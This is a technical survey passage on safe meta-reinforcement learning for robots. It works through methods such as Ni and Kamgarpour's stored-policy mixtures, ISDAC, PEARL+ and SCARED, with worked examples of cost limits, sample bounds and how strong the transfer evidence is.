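Xu and Zhu compared their method with Meta-CPO and two other baselines in six simulated environments. Robots run, walk or hop in Half-Cheetah, Humanoid and Hopper, and have to avoid collisions in Car-Circle, Point-Button and Point-Circle.

Their results for Half-Cheetah and Point-Circle show the highest accumulated cost on any test task over about 15 adaptation steps, so the results cover safety during adaptation as well as at the end.

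Xu and Zhu report reductions in computing time of up to 70 percent per training iteration and 50 percent in testing. These make it practical to train on more tasks or use larger networks. They don't mean that a robot needs half as many runs on the new task, which would matter more for safety if each run carried some risk.

### Tasks that arrive one after another

A robot may face a series of tasks, each depending on the last. For instance, a delivery robot that has just left a warehouse might usually go to a loading bay next. In *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning*, Yuan, Xu and Zhu (2025) use this pattern to choose a starting policy for each new task. For this choice, the learner treats the current task as the state and the next task's starting parameters as the action.

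Suppose dry and wet floors alternate. A method that learns one starting policy for all tasks has to compromise between the two, while a method that uses the current task to predict the next can prepare for a wet floor when the current one is dry. This advantage disappears if the next task is unrelated to the current one.

Yuan, Xu and Zhu mask the policy by reducing the probability of unsafe actions to a small value. That value has to be very small if the robot makes many decisions. To keep the chance of any unsafe action in 1,000 steps to 1 percent, the probability per step has to be about 0.00001. Masking also requires unsafe actions to be identified correctly on the new task, which is the same difficulty as in transferring a safety critic.

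### Covering a range of tasks with a finite set

When the agent doesn't know its task, it can't calculate the advantages that Xu and Zhu's update needs. Ni and Kamgarpour's agent does most of its training beforehand in a simulator, where violations are harmless. It solves a set of representative tasks and stores the resulting policies. On the new task, it only has to find a stored policy that works.

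This is possible because similar tasks have similar solutions. If two tasks are at distance $D$, the largest of the four gaps in reward, cost, starting states and dynamics, then any policy's expected total reward or cost differs between them by at most

$$L\,D, \qquad L = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

when rewards and costs per step are at most 1 in size. At $\gamma = 0.9$, $L$ is 190, so a distance of 0.01 can change the total by up to 1.9.

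The number of stored tasks depends on the covering number $\mathcal{C}_\varepsilon(\delta)$, the smallest number of tasks such that a new task drawn from the distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of at least one of them with probability at least $1-\delta$. Suppose the only unknown is how slippery the floor is, and the possible values span a distance of 0.2. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each stored task covers a span of 0.02, so ten tasks cover the whole range. With two such unknowns that vary independently, it takes about 100 tasks, and with five, about 100,000. The number can be much smaller if most tasks cluster around typical values.

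The training algorithm samples tasks and repeatedly picks the one whose neighbourhood contains the most uncovered tasks, stopping when only a small fraction remain uncovered. If its estimate of the coverage is too uncertain, it starts again with a larger sample. For each task it picks, it stores a nearly optimal policy and that policy's expected reward and cost. It also finds one policy that is safe on all the picked tasks and records its expected reward and cost on each.

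The proof requires very fine coverage. If the safe policy's cost is at least 0.5 below the limit on every task and $\gamma = 0.9$, then $\varepsilon$ can be at most about 0.0003. The slippery floor then needs about 300 stored tasks instead of ten. For the overall guarantee to hold with 95 percent probability, $\delta$ has to be about 0.0006, and the algorithm then begins by sampling some 130 million tasks. Few simulators are fast enough for that, so an engineer would have to use a coarser set and give up the formal guarantee.

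### Mixing in a better policy

On the new task, the agent begins with the safe policy $\pi_s$ and selects the stored policy $\pi_l$ with the highest predicted reward as a candidate. It then runs the mixture

$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_s + \alpha\,\pi_l$$

where the weight $\alpha$ starts at 0. To run the mixture, the agent draws one of the two policies at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. This makes the expected cost easy to predict, because it is exactly the weighted average of the two policies' costs. If the agent switched between policies at every step, it could end up in states that neither policy visits by itself.

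Ni and Kamgarpour write safety as a margin that must not be negative. In terms of cost, it is $v(\pi) = d - J_c(\pi)$, the room left below the limit. If the safe policy has a margin of 0.5 and the candidate has a margin of −1, the mixture is feasible as long as

$$0.5\,(1-\alpha) - \alpha \ge 0$$

so the weight can be at most one third.

The agent doesn't know the candidate's margin on the new task, so the algorithm at first assumes the lowest possible value, which is −10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. If the safe policy's margin is 0.5, a mixture of the two policies is then feasible only if the candidate's weight is at most 4.8 percent. The algorithm uses about half that weight, because its test has so far confirmed only about half of the safe policy's predicted margin.

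After each episode, the agent compares its average reward and cost with the stored predictions for the mixture. It discards the candidate if either differs by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4K/\delta)}{n\,(1-\gamma)^2}} + \varepsilon\,(L+1)$$

where $K$ is the total number of episodes planned and $n$ is the number since the weight last changed. The first term allows for chance, and the second for small differences between the new task and the nearest stored one. If the agent discards a candidate, it returns to the safe policy and tries the stored policy with the next highest predicted reward.

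If a candidate survives long enough, the agent raises its weight. When $\varepsilon$ is negligible, each increase multiplies the odds of choosing the candidate, $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, by 1.5. A weight that starts at 2.4 percent passes 90 percent after 15 increases. The weight approaches 100 percent but never reaches it.

The elimination test may keep a bad candidate for a while, but with high probability it never discards the stored policy that suits the new task. The agent always tries the candidate with the highest predicted reward first, so it never settles for a mediocre one while a better one is available. The published pseudocode needs one correction in practice, because it adds up rewards and costs without discounting them, although the stored predictions are discounted.

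### A feasible mixture can contain an infeasible policy

Suppose the cost limit is 1.5, the safe policy costs 1 and the candidate costs 2.5. With a weight of one third, the average cost is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 2.5 = 1.5$$

and the mixture is feasible. But in a third of its episodes, the agent runs a policy that breaks the limit by 1, and it does so from start to finish. Anytime safety allows this, because the definition applies to the mixture.

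Whether it matters depends on what the limit is for. If the limit is on gearbox wear, only the total counts and the mixture is fine. If each episode carries a different passenger, a third of the passengers ride with a policy that would fail the safety requirement by itself. Every passenger does face the same expected cost before the draw, and even an ordinary feasible policy can crash in some episodes, but the agent knows which policy was drawn before it sets off, so it could have chosen the safer one for that passenger.

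In this example, the candidate's weight would probably not reach one third. If the algorithm predicted that the candidate's cost would be exactly at the limit, its test would, with high probability, discard the candidate by the time the weight reached 22 percent. That could still take a long time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.01$ and a budget of ten million episodes, the constants in the proof require about 280,000 episodes before the candidate gets any weight. If the candidate's reward matched the prediction, the agent could run the infeasible candidate about 60,000 times before its weight passed 10 percent, while every mixture remained feasible.

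These constants come from a worst-case proof, and a practical version could use smaller ones. An engineer who wants protection in every episode could require each candidate to be feasible by itself, but would then need another way to test candidates safely.

### How many samples the new task needs

Let $\xi$ be the safe policy's guaranteed margin. To find a feasible policy within a constant multiple of $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable reward, without running an infeasible policy on the way, the algorithm needs at most on the order of

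$$\frac{\mathcal{C}_{\xi\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3}(\delta)}{\xi^2\,\varepsilon^2\,(1-\gamma)^5}$$

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. In words, the agent needs more experience if the tasks are more varied, if the safe policy has less room to spare, if the result has to be closer to optimal, or if distant rewards matter more. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ and also calls for finer coverage. With one unknown quantity, the covering number doubles, so the total rises eightfold.

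Ni and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound of the same order. They construct a family of tasks that differ only in one transition probability, which could be at any of many places, so a learner has to check every place. The bound holds even for a learner that can test any action in any state and doesn't have to explore safely. For the hardest families of tasks, then, safe exploration increases the number of samples needed by at most logarithmic factors. Easier families may need far fewer samples.

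Safe exploration can still reduce reward. Regret is the total reward an agent loses, over all episodes, compared with running the best policy from the start. When Ni and Kamgarpour remove the safe policy from their method and run each candidate at full weight, the main term in their bound on regret is multiplied by $\xi(1-\gamma)$. At $\xi = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this makes the term 20 times smaller. These are upper bounds, so the difference in actual regret may be smaller.

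The benefit of earlier training depends mostly on how many quantities are unknown. For the best comparable method without a training phase that Ni and Kamgarpour cite, the bound has $|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|/(1-\gamma)$ in place of the covering number. In a grid of 49 squares with four actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, that is about 96,000. With $\xi = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and one unknown that spans a distance of 0.2, the covering number is about 2,000, so training helps a lot. With two such unknowns, it is about 4 million, and the bound is better without training. Ni and Kamgarpour likewise say that the training phase offers little benefit when many quantities vary uniformly.

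### A gridworld with unknown noise

Ni and Kamgarpour tested their algorithm in a 7×7 gridworld, where an agent has to reach a goal and limit its time in unsafe areas. The tasks differ in how often the agent moves in a random direction instead of the one it chose. The best route is a shortcut between two unsafe areas when this noise is low, but the agent does better to take a longer route along the edge when it is high.

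Each step in an unsafe area carries a penalty of 10, and the discounted sum of penalties must not exceed 1.5. The noise level ranges from 0 to 0.5 and is typically around 0.3. The safe policy is the best policy for a noise level of 0.5, because a policy that stays within the limit at the highest noise level also does so at lower levels.

Ni and Kamgarpour drew ten test tasks and compared their algorithm with Xu and Zhu's method and with DOPE+ and LB-SGD, two methods without a training phase. All four started from the same safe policy and stayed within the safety limit throughout. Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm had about 50 percent lower regret than the best of the other three.

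The experiment supports storing solutions, since the other methods had the same safe start but had to learn how to improve on it. Xu and Zhu's method also stayed safe though the agent did not know the noise level, so its guarantee may be less fragile in small problems than the theory suggests. But the test favoured stored policies. Only one number was unknown, the simulator matched the test tasks exactly, and the problem was small enough to calculate optimal policies directly. A legged robot with an unknown load, worn joints and a slippery floor would need a much larger set of stored policies.

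### When no policy is safe on every task

Both proofs rely on the simultaneous Slater condition, which requires a single policy to satisfy the constraints of every task by a margin of at least some $\xi > 0$. Ni and Kamgarpour give the example of autonomous driving, where the condition holds if some policy avoids all collisions in every task.

The condition can fail even when each task is easy. Suppose a robot at a junction has to turn left or right. In one building the left turn leads to a staircase, and in another the right turn does. The robot can't tell which building it is in. Turning toward the staircase has a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.4. If the robot turns left with probability $p$, its expected cost is $p$ in the first building and $1-p$ in the second. One of these is always at least 0.5, so no policy is feasible in both buildings, although a robot that knew which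 building it was in could avoid the staircase every time.

With a limit of 0.6, turning each way half the time would be feasible with a margin of only 0.1. If the robot could also stop at the junction with no safety cost, the margin would be 0.6, and the factor $1/\xi^2$ in the sample bound would be 36 times smaller. So the condition is most plausible for machines that can stop safely. A drone in flight can't do this, and a robot with a disabled joint may need different movements to stay upright depending on which joint has failed.

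A policy that stands still affects the two methods differently. Xu and Zhu's update multiplies the old probability of each action, so an action with a probability of zero stays at zero, and a very unlikely one may need several updates to become common. Their meta-policy therefore has to keep useful actions available. Ni and Kamgarpour's agent gets useful behaviour from its stored policies, so its safe policy can stand still as long as its margin is large. Their sample bound is better for a policy that stands still with a large margin than for a useful one with a small margin.

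### A task outside the distribution

Both methods also assume that the new task comes from the training distribution. If it doesn't, the first policy may be unsafe. Ni and Kamgarpour leave this problem (distribution shift) to future work, but their bound on the difference between tasks gives an idea of how much a task can change before the safe policy might become infeasible. With a margin of 0.5 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy is certain to remain feasible only if the new task is within about 0.0026 of a task on which it has that margin. Many larger changes would do no harm, but the proof can't be used to identify them.

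If the starting policy is infeasible, Xu and Zhu's method can lose its guarantee, and its constraint may have no solution. In the example of the robot that drives fast or slowly, one update can lower the upper bound on cost by at most 1.2, so no update satisfies the constraint if the starting policy exceeds the limit by 2. The agent could ignore reward and only reduce cost until it is within the limit, as CPO does, but it would run infeasible policies in the meantime.

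Ni and Kamgarpour's elimination test offers some warning that a task is unfamiliar. If the safe policy's cost on the new task doesn't match any of the stored predictions, the agent will discard candidates one by one until none are left. Their pseudocode doesn't specify what to do then. An engineer could have the robot stop at this point, but the test needs many episodes to reach it, and the safe policy may be breaking the limit in all of them.

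Training on a wider range of tasks makes a new task less likely to fall outside the training distribution, but it also makes the shared policy more cautious. A robot that has to stop within 2 metres can drive at up to 4.5 metres per second if its brakes always slow it by 5 metres per second squared. If the training tasks include floors where the brakes slow it by only 0.5, the robot has to start at no more than 1.4 metres per second on every floor. If they include ice with no grip, the only safe policy is to stay parked.

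## Adapting by inferring the task from experience

A robot that starts with the same policy on every floor has to drive slowly enough for the most slippery one. If it can work out which floor it is on, it needs to be that cautious only until it knows. Some agents can adapt this way without changing any parameters. Their policy takes recent experience as an extra input, and by training on many tasks, it learns to infer the current task from that experience.

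Safety methods of this kind build mainly on two earlier methods that had no safety constraints. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of them, PEARL. A neural network encoder converts each recorded step into a Gaussian distribution over a short vector that describes the task. PEARL multiplies these distributions, so the estimate narrows as data accumulate. If each step contributes a variance of 1, a hundred steps reduce it to 0.01. The agent then draws one vector from the resulting distribution and acts for a whole episode as if that vector were correct. In the first episode it has no data, so it draws the vector from a standard normal distribution.

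*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) gives the policy the whole estimate of the task, including how uncertain it is, and updates that estimate at every step. The agent can then learn to explore while it is uncertain and to stop once knowing more would not raise its reward. On simulated walking and running robots, VariBAD adapted within the first episode, while PEARL did not perform well until the third.

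### Safety depends on what the robot knows

Li and colleagues combine a belief about the task with a safety critic. They define the information state as the pair $(s,b)$. Here $s$ is the physical state, and $b(z)$ is the probability that the agent is facing task $z$, given everything it has observed. After the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(z) = \frac{P(o \mid s,a,z)\,b(z)}{\sum_{z'}P(o \mid s,a,z')\,b(z')}$$

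Suppose the robot in the corridor is driving at 4 metres per second, 2 metres from the wall. It can stop in time if the floor grips, but not if it is slippery. If the floor is slippery with probability $p$, the robot's chance of staying safe is $1-p$ even if it brakes immediately. A filter that requires a 0.95 chance of safety therefore allows braking only if $p$ is at most 0.05. If $p$ is 0.2, no action passes, and braking still ends in a collision one time in five. The filter has to act earlier, while the robot can still stop on either floor.

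Evidence can make that early caution unnecessary. Suppose the robot taps its brakes 5 metres from the wall, where it has room to stop on either floor, and this test identifies the floor correctly 90 percent of the time. If $p = 0.2$ before the test, a reading of "grips" lowers $p$ to 0.027, so the robot can keep its speed. A reading of "slippery" raises $p$ to 0.69, so the robot brakes while it still has room. It collides only if the floor is slippery and the reading is wrong, which happens in 2 percent of runs, compared with 20 percent for a robot that drives on without testing.

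### The safety value

Li and colleagues define the safety value of a policy as the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state. Let $g(s)$ be 1 if the current state is safe and 0 otherwise. The highest achievable safety value satisfies

$$Q^*(s,b,a) = g(s)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',b',a')\Big]$$

where the average covers the possible tasks, weighted by the belief, and what the agent may observe next. The safety rule may differ between tasks, but the agent is assumed to observe whether its current state is safe.

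The maximum comes after the belief update, so the safety value of an action includes the benefit of revealing the task. In the junction example, the staircase is on the robot's left in one building and on its right in the other. If both buildings are equally likely, turning immediately has a safety value of 0.5. If the robot can first read a sign that is right 90 percent of the time, reading it has a safety value of 0.9. A policy that follows the sign has a 10 percent chance of falling in either building, so a single policy that uses experience can be feasible on every task even when no policy without memory is.

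Because the undiscounted equation is hard to learn from, Li and colleagues also give a discounted form:

$$Q_\gamma^*(s,b,a) = g(s)\Big((1-\gamma) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q_\gamma^*(s',b',a')\Big]\Big)$$

For a given policy, this kind of value is one minus the discounted failure probability that other safety critics estimate. The discounted equation has a unique solution. Li and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy, the discounted value approaches the probability of staying safe forever as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

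$\gamma$ matters as much here as for other critics. On the slippery floor, a robot that makes fifty decisions a second would hit the wall about 31 steps after it started braking. At $\gamma = 0.99$, its discounted safety value is about $1 - 0.73p$, so a 0.95 filter allows $p$ up to about 0.07 instead of 0.05. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is at least 0.96 even when the robot is certain that the floor is slippery, so the filter never acts.

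### From the equation to an algorithm

Exact beliefs are impractical when there are many possible tasks, so Li and colleagues approximate them in an algorithm called Information Safety Dual Actor-Critic (ISDAC). Apart from an ordinary reward critic, it has four main parts:

- The encoder works much like PEARL's, but its input also includes the safety measurements. It outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution over task vectors.
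- The task actor is a policy that proposes actions to earn reward. It varies its actions to encourage exploration.
- The safety actor is a recovery policy that always chooses the action it considers safest.
- The safety critic estimates the discounted safety value from the physical state, the action and a task vector. It consists of two networks, and the algorithm uses the lower of their estimates.

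At each step, the agent draws a task vector $\xi$ from the encoder's distribution, and the task actor proposes an action. If the critic's estimate for that action is below $1-\delta$, the agent takes the safety actor's action instead. It then adds the new observation to its experience. On a new task, all the networks stay fixed and only the stored experience changes.

During training, the safety critic learns to match the target

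$$g(s)\Big((1-\gamma) + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\pi_{\text{safe}}(s',\xi),\xi\big)\Big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety actor. The estimate therefore assumes that the safety actor takes over from the next step, so, as with other critics that assume safe behaviour later, small risks can add up if the task actor keeps taking them. A penalty weight also trains the task actor to propose actions that pass, so that it does not rely on the filter alone. The encoder learns from the errors of both critics, which encourages it to record whatever about the task affects reward or safety.

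### Near-zero violations on two running tasks

Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on two versions of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with three random seeds. The first version has only two tasks, running forwards and running backwards, each as fast as possible without exceeding a speed of 6. In the second, the robot has to match a target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5. This version has 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks, each with its own target. The robot can safely reach targets below 1.5, but it has to give up some reward when the target is higher.

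The experiments compared ISDAC with PEARL and with PEARL-Lagrangian, which adds a penalty to keep the expected total cost within a limit. PEARL earned high rewards but often broke the speed limit. PEARL-Lagrangian broke it less often, though still well above zero. ISDAC had close to zero violations in both versions and earned competitive rewards. At low target speeds, it did about as well as PEARL.

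These results support using a state-wise critic with a filter, but they barely test the idea that safety depends on belief. Within each version, only the reward changes between tasks, while the speed limit and the robot's dynamics stay the same. A critic could therefore judge whether the robot is about to exceed the limit without knowing the task. A better test would vary the floor or the robot's joints, so that the same movement was safe in some tasks and unsafe in others. Breaking a speed limit is also easier to recover from than hitting a wall, because the robot can slow down again.

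### How the approximation can lose uncertainty

The safety equation uses the full belief, but ISDAC's critic receives only one task vector drawn from it. Suppose $p$ is 0.2 and the encoder gives clearly different vectors for the two floors. On 80 percent of steps, the agent draws a vector for a floor that grips, and the critic rates the robot as safe. An exact critic would give a value of 0.8 on every step, so a filter with a threshold of 0.95 would intervene immediately. ISDAC draws a new vector on each step, so it has an 89 percent chance of drawing a slippery floor at least once in ten steps, but by the time it does, the robot may be too close to the wall.

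In practice the vectors may overlap, and the critic may learn to treat ambiguous vectors cautiously. A more direct solution would be to give the critic the mean and spread of the estimate, as VariBAD does for its policy.

At the start of a new task, ISDAC's critics may also receive task vectors unlike those they were trained on. During training, the encoder infers these vectors from batches of recorded experience, but on the first step of a new task it has almost no experience to use. Li and colleagues plot violations against the amount of meta-training, which does not show whether the remaining violations happen in the first few steps of a task.

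### Acting before there is any evidence

PEARL's results show how dangerous those first steps can be. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Pre-Adaptation of Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured PEARL's failure rate before and after it gathered experience on a new task. Failure meant an unhealthy pose, such as falling or slipping, in the two walking tasks and a crash while merging onto a motorway in the third task.

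| Task | PEARL, no experience | PEARL, after one episode | PEARL+, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 60.7% | 2.9% | About 0% |
| Four-legged walker | 33.3% | About 0% | About 0% |
| Motorway merging | 27.5% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

PEARL was nearly safe after a single episode, but it became so by failing often in that episode. Scores that exclude the first episode leave out these failures. Rakelly and colleagues, for instance, calculated PEARL's final performance only from episodes after the first two.

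Wen and colleagues designed PEARL+ to fix the problem. It also trains the policy to perform well with a task vector drawn at random, as on the first episode of a new task. A separate critic estimates this performance, and a weight $\alpha$ sets how much it counts. The policy therefore learns to behave acceptably before it knows the task.

The choice of weight involves a trade-off between safety before and after adaptation. In the merging task, a weight of 5 almost eliminated crashes before adaptation, but the car crashed in 11.8 percent of trials afterward. A weight of 0.01 made the car safe after adaptation but left a crash rate of 35 percent beforehand. Wen and colleagues recommend a weight of 0.1, which gave a crash rate of 2.5 percent before adaptation in this comparison. That is far above both the 0.04 percent in their main results and their safety standard of 0.1 percent, so the size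 of the improvement is more certain than the final failure rate.

An earlier method uses a model of the dynamics to protect the first steps. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*, split the prediction of the next state into two parts:

$$s' = h(s,a) + g(s,a,C)$$

Here $h$ is a model learned beforehand in a simulator, and $g$ is a learned correction that depends on $C$, the experience from the current episode. The agent simulates possible action sequences 20 steps ahead. It judges each sequence by its worst predicted outcomes and heavily penalises any that looks unsafe under either the corrected model or $h$ alone.

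Checking both models protects the agent from a bad correction early in training. If the correction wrongly predicts that the robot can stop in 1 metre, the agent must still allow the 1.6 metres that the original model predicts. But if the original model is based on a floor with good grip, checking it adds no protection on a slippery floor.

Chen, Liu and colleagues tested this method with ten random seeds on two simulated systems. One was a cart that had to swing up a pole. The simulator's model assumed a 0.6-metre pole, but the actual length varied between 0.2 and 1 metre, and the masses varied too. The other was a robot arm that had to bring medicine to a patient's mouth without touching the patient, who moved differently in each episode. The method had fewer violations than a MAML-trained dynamics model, and the extra check reduced them further while lowering reward only slightly. Most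 remaining violations happened when the pole and cart differed most from the simulator's model, or when the patient's head moved forward quickly.

A designer can also start with a guaranteed bound instead of a learned guess. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes shields whose proofs contain bounds on unknown quantities. The agent tightens these bounds as it makes observations. In the corridor, the shield could first assume the weakest braking the designer considers possible, then allow higher speeds as tests raise this lower bound on braking strength. This protects the robot from its first step onward if the initial bound is correct, but someone has to write a mathematical model of the robot.

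If conditions follow a pattern, the agent can make a better first guess about them. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) predicts the conditions of coming episodes, such as traffic density, from those of earlier ones. It then restricts a simulated car's actions using cautious estimates of the car's future distance from other vehicles. This substantially reduced collisions, including at levels of change outside the training range. But forecasting is of little help with faults that appear without warning.

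### Tasks unlike those in training

Inference can also fail when the agent has plenty of evidence. Suppose the robot trained only on floors where it can brake at 5 or 2.5 metres per second squared, and the new floor allows only 1.5. The robot will become nearly certain that it is on the 2.5 floor, because that is the closest match it knows. At 4 metres per second, it will expect to stop in 3.2 metres but will need 5.3. Zintgraf and colleagues warn that, outside the training distribution, the inference will be wrong and the policy may be unable to interpret its result. They suggest that large prediction errors could alert the agent that it is on an unfamiliar task.

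*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents SCARED, a method for tasks that differ more from those in training. A Transformer, a type of neural network that processes long sequences, receives the agent's history over many episodes, including every reward and cost. The method has no explicit belief. Training maximises the total reward over all the episodes, so the network does better if it learns its own way of using that history.

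The agent also receives a cost budget $\delta$ at the start of each episode, and its remaining budget falls as it incurs costs. Training uses many budgets, so a user can choose one for the new task without retraining. The aim is to maximise total reward over $K$ episodes while keeping the expected cost of each episode within the budget.

### An exact penalty for overspending

A separate penalty weight for each episode would be unstable to train, while a penalty on total cost would let cheap episodes pay for expensive ones. With a budget of 10, for instance, episodes that cost 4 and 16 average out to exactly the limit. Moeini and colleagues instead use a single weight $\lambda$ and penalise only overspending:

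$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^K G_k\Big] - \lambda\sum_{k=1}^K \max\big\{0,\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[C_k]-\delta\big\}$$

$G_k$ and $C_k$ are the total reward and cost of episode $k$. If the two episodes in the example have expected costs of 4 and 16, the penalty is $6\lambda$. After each policy update, $\lambda$ rises if the highest episode cost is over budget and falls if it is under budget.

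They call this an exact penalty because a finite weight is enough to enforce the budget. If exceeding the budget by one unit can never add more than 3 points, any weight above 3 makes the penalty larger than the gain. Moeini and colleagues prove that whenever the policy and the weight both stop changing, the policy is feasible and optimal. The proof assumes that each update finds the best policy for the current weight, and it does not show that training will reach a point where both stop changing.

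Their implementation is stricter than the formula because it raises $\lambda$ according to the highest cost observed in a series of episodes, not the highest expected cost. Suppose every episode has an expected cost of 8 and a budget of 10, but costs vary by chance. The highest cost in 50 episodes will probably exceed 10, so $\lambda$ will rise even though the policy is feasible. This probably makes the agent more cautious than the CMDP requires, which is useful if a single high-cost episode matters.

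### From the centre of the map to the edge

In the simplest experiment, an agent must find a hidden goal on a 9×9 grid with 25 hidden obstacles. It senses only its own position and learns where an obstacle is by stepping on it, which incurs a cost of 1. It has 50 episodes of up to 30 steps on each map. In training, goals and obstacles are mostly near the centre, where the agent starts, but in testing they are mostly near the edge. The probability of placing one at distance $d$ from the centre is proportional to $e^{-d/2}$ in training and $e^{d/2}$ in testing.

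Moeini and colleagues prove that the overlap between the two distributions shrinks to zero as the ½ in these exponents grows without limit. At ½, a corner is about 17 times less likely than the centre in training and 17 times more likely in testing. For the position of a single object, the total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.49, where 1 means no overlap. A whole test map with 25 obstacles differs more clearly from a typical training map. This is a harder test than placing goals between familiar ones, but the rules, the grid and the agent's movements stay the same.

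They also tested SCARED on continuous versions of this task with two simulated robots, Point and Car, and on HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant with speed limits that were not used in training but fell within the same range. In all five environments, SCARED earned more reward and incurred less cost as its history grew. Across 100 budgets per environment, larger budgets led to higher rewards, and nearly all episodes stayed within their budget.

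The baselines were less reliable. Xu and Zhu's method, which guarantees anytime safety under its own assumptions, earned good rewards on the speed-limit tasks but didn't reduce violations. It kept no memory between episodes. Another baseline, safe algorithm distillation, trains a Transformer to imitate a safe reinforcement learning algorithm from records of its learning. It did fairly well on the grid but not on the other tasks. Its training on the grid used about 4 million steps of experience, compared with about 1 million for SCARED.

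SCARED's incident budget is there partly to let the agent gather information. If the 25 obstacles were spread evenly, an agent entering five unexplored squares would hit about 1.5 of them on average, so with a budget of zero it could hardly explore. Such incidents are acceptable if they mean a scratched wheel, but not if they mean hitting a person. A robot that can test its brakes far from the wall, however, can identify the task without an accident.

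### Correcting the agent between episodes

In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) returned to the distillation baseline and changed the behaviour it imitates. Their new teacher explores more when it has more budget left. After its first reward or cost, it switches to the best known behaviour that fits the remaining budget.

They also added a correction for use on the new task. A small network predicts the immediate cost $\hat c$ of each action, and the agent changes its action probabilities to

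$$\pi_\lambda(a) \propto \pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)}$$

Suppose a policy is equally likely to choose a risky action with a predicted cost of 1 or a safe action with a predicted cost of 0. With $\lambda = 2$, the probability of the risky action falls from 0.5 to 0.12. The weight $\lambda$ rises after an episode that exceeds the budget and falls after one that stays below it, while the network's parameters remain fixed. In tests on the same five task families, this correction lowered the average episode cost in all five but also lowered the final reward in four.

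The correction can respond when the agent exceeds its cost budget, and it does not depend on the Transformer detecting this, which could help on unfamiliar tasks. But $\lambda$ starts at zero, so the correction gives no protection in the first episode. It also considers only the cost of the next step, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge. For a robot 0.52 metres from a wall, coasting incurs no cost on that step, so the correction would not discourage coasting even though it would make a collision unavoidable.

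## How strong the transfer evidence is

Most of the methods described so far reduced accidents on new tasks in their designers' own tests. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers counted accidents and what they compared their methods with. An agent that never adapts is a useful comparison. For example, *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained one cautious policy in simulation and used it unchanged on real robots.

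| Study | What changed | When the accident count applies | Compared with | Training runs per method | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Goal or friction | During learning | Plain SAC and four safe learning methods | Not stated | Simulation |
| Zhang and colleagues | Dynamics | During adaptation | Other methods, including their model without a safety penalty | 10 | Simulation |
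| Luo and colleagues | Dynamics | During learning, leaving out the target log | Agent without safety, critic from the target log alone, pooled critic, CARL | 5 | Simulation |
| Grbic and Risi | Goal | During learning | Learning from scratch, ordinary pre-training | 10 | Simulation |
| Yang and colleagues | Goal | During learning | Constrained pre-training, help from an expert | 10 | Simulation |
| Cho and Sun | Layout and cost limit | During testing, as average cost | CPO, TRPO, meta-learned TRPO | 3 | Simulation |
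| Li and colleagues | Reward | In test episodes, with no separate count for the first steps | PEARL with and without a cost penalty | 3 | Simulation |
| Ni and Kamgarpour | Noise in movement | During learning | Xu and Zhu's method, DOPE+, LB-SGD | 10 | Simulation |
| Tabbara and colleagues | Robot | After training | No filter, reduced filters, another vision system | 5, one per held-out robot | Simulation |
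| As and colleagues | Simulator to real robot | After training | Three methods that do not adapt | 5 | Simulation and hardware |

Three runs per method are very few. If two methods are equally safe, there is a 1 in 20 chance that all three runs of the first will be safer than all three runs of the second. With five runs each, the chance is 1 in 252. A paper that compares several methods on several tasks has many opportunities for such a coincidence.

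Repeating runs on the same target task doesn't show how a method would do on other targets. Luo and colleagues trained each method five times in their cartpole test, but every run used a pole of the same length. Ni and Kamgarpour drew a new task for each of their ten runs, which gives better evidence about the task distribution, though only one number varied between tasks.

### How many new tasks repay the source accidents

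Most of these studies treat accidents on source tasks as free. That is reasonable in a simulator but not on a real robot. Suppose source training causes $S$ incidents, and each counts $w$ times as much as an incident on a target task. An agent that learns each new task from scratch has $F$ incidents per task, and transfer reduces this to $T$. After $n$ new tasks, transfer has caused less harm in total if

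$$wS + nT < nF, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > \frac{wS}{F-T}$$

With $S = 10{,}000$, $F = 400$ and $T = 200$, transfer breaks even after 50 tasks if a source incident is as bad as a target incident. If simulated failures do no harm, $w$ is zero and transfer is ahead from the first task. For a slow robot that falls onto a mat, $w$ might be 0.01, and transfer would also be ahead after one task.

The result is sensitive to errors in $F - T$. At $w = 1$, transfer breaks even after 100 tasks if the true saving is 100 incidents per task, but after 33 if it is 300. If the saving is negative, transfer never breaks even, and every new task adds to the loss.

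Any accidents needed to prepare for a target task also belong in $T$. Luo and colleagues' forty-episode HalfCheetah log contains 2,400 violations, but one fall can count as many violations. If the robot fell once per episode, the log would add 40 accidents per task, and the illustrative break-even point would rise from 50 tasks to 63. If all 2,400 violations were separate accidents, making each log would cause more accidents than the critic prevented, so transfer would never reduce the total.

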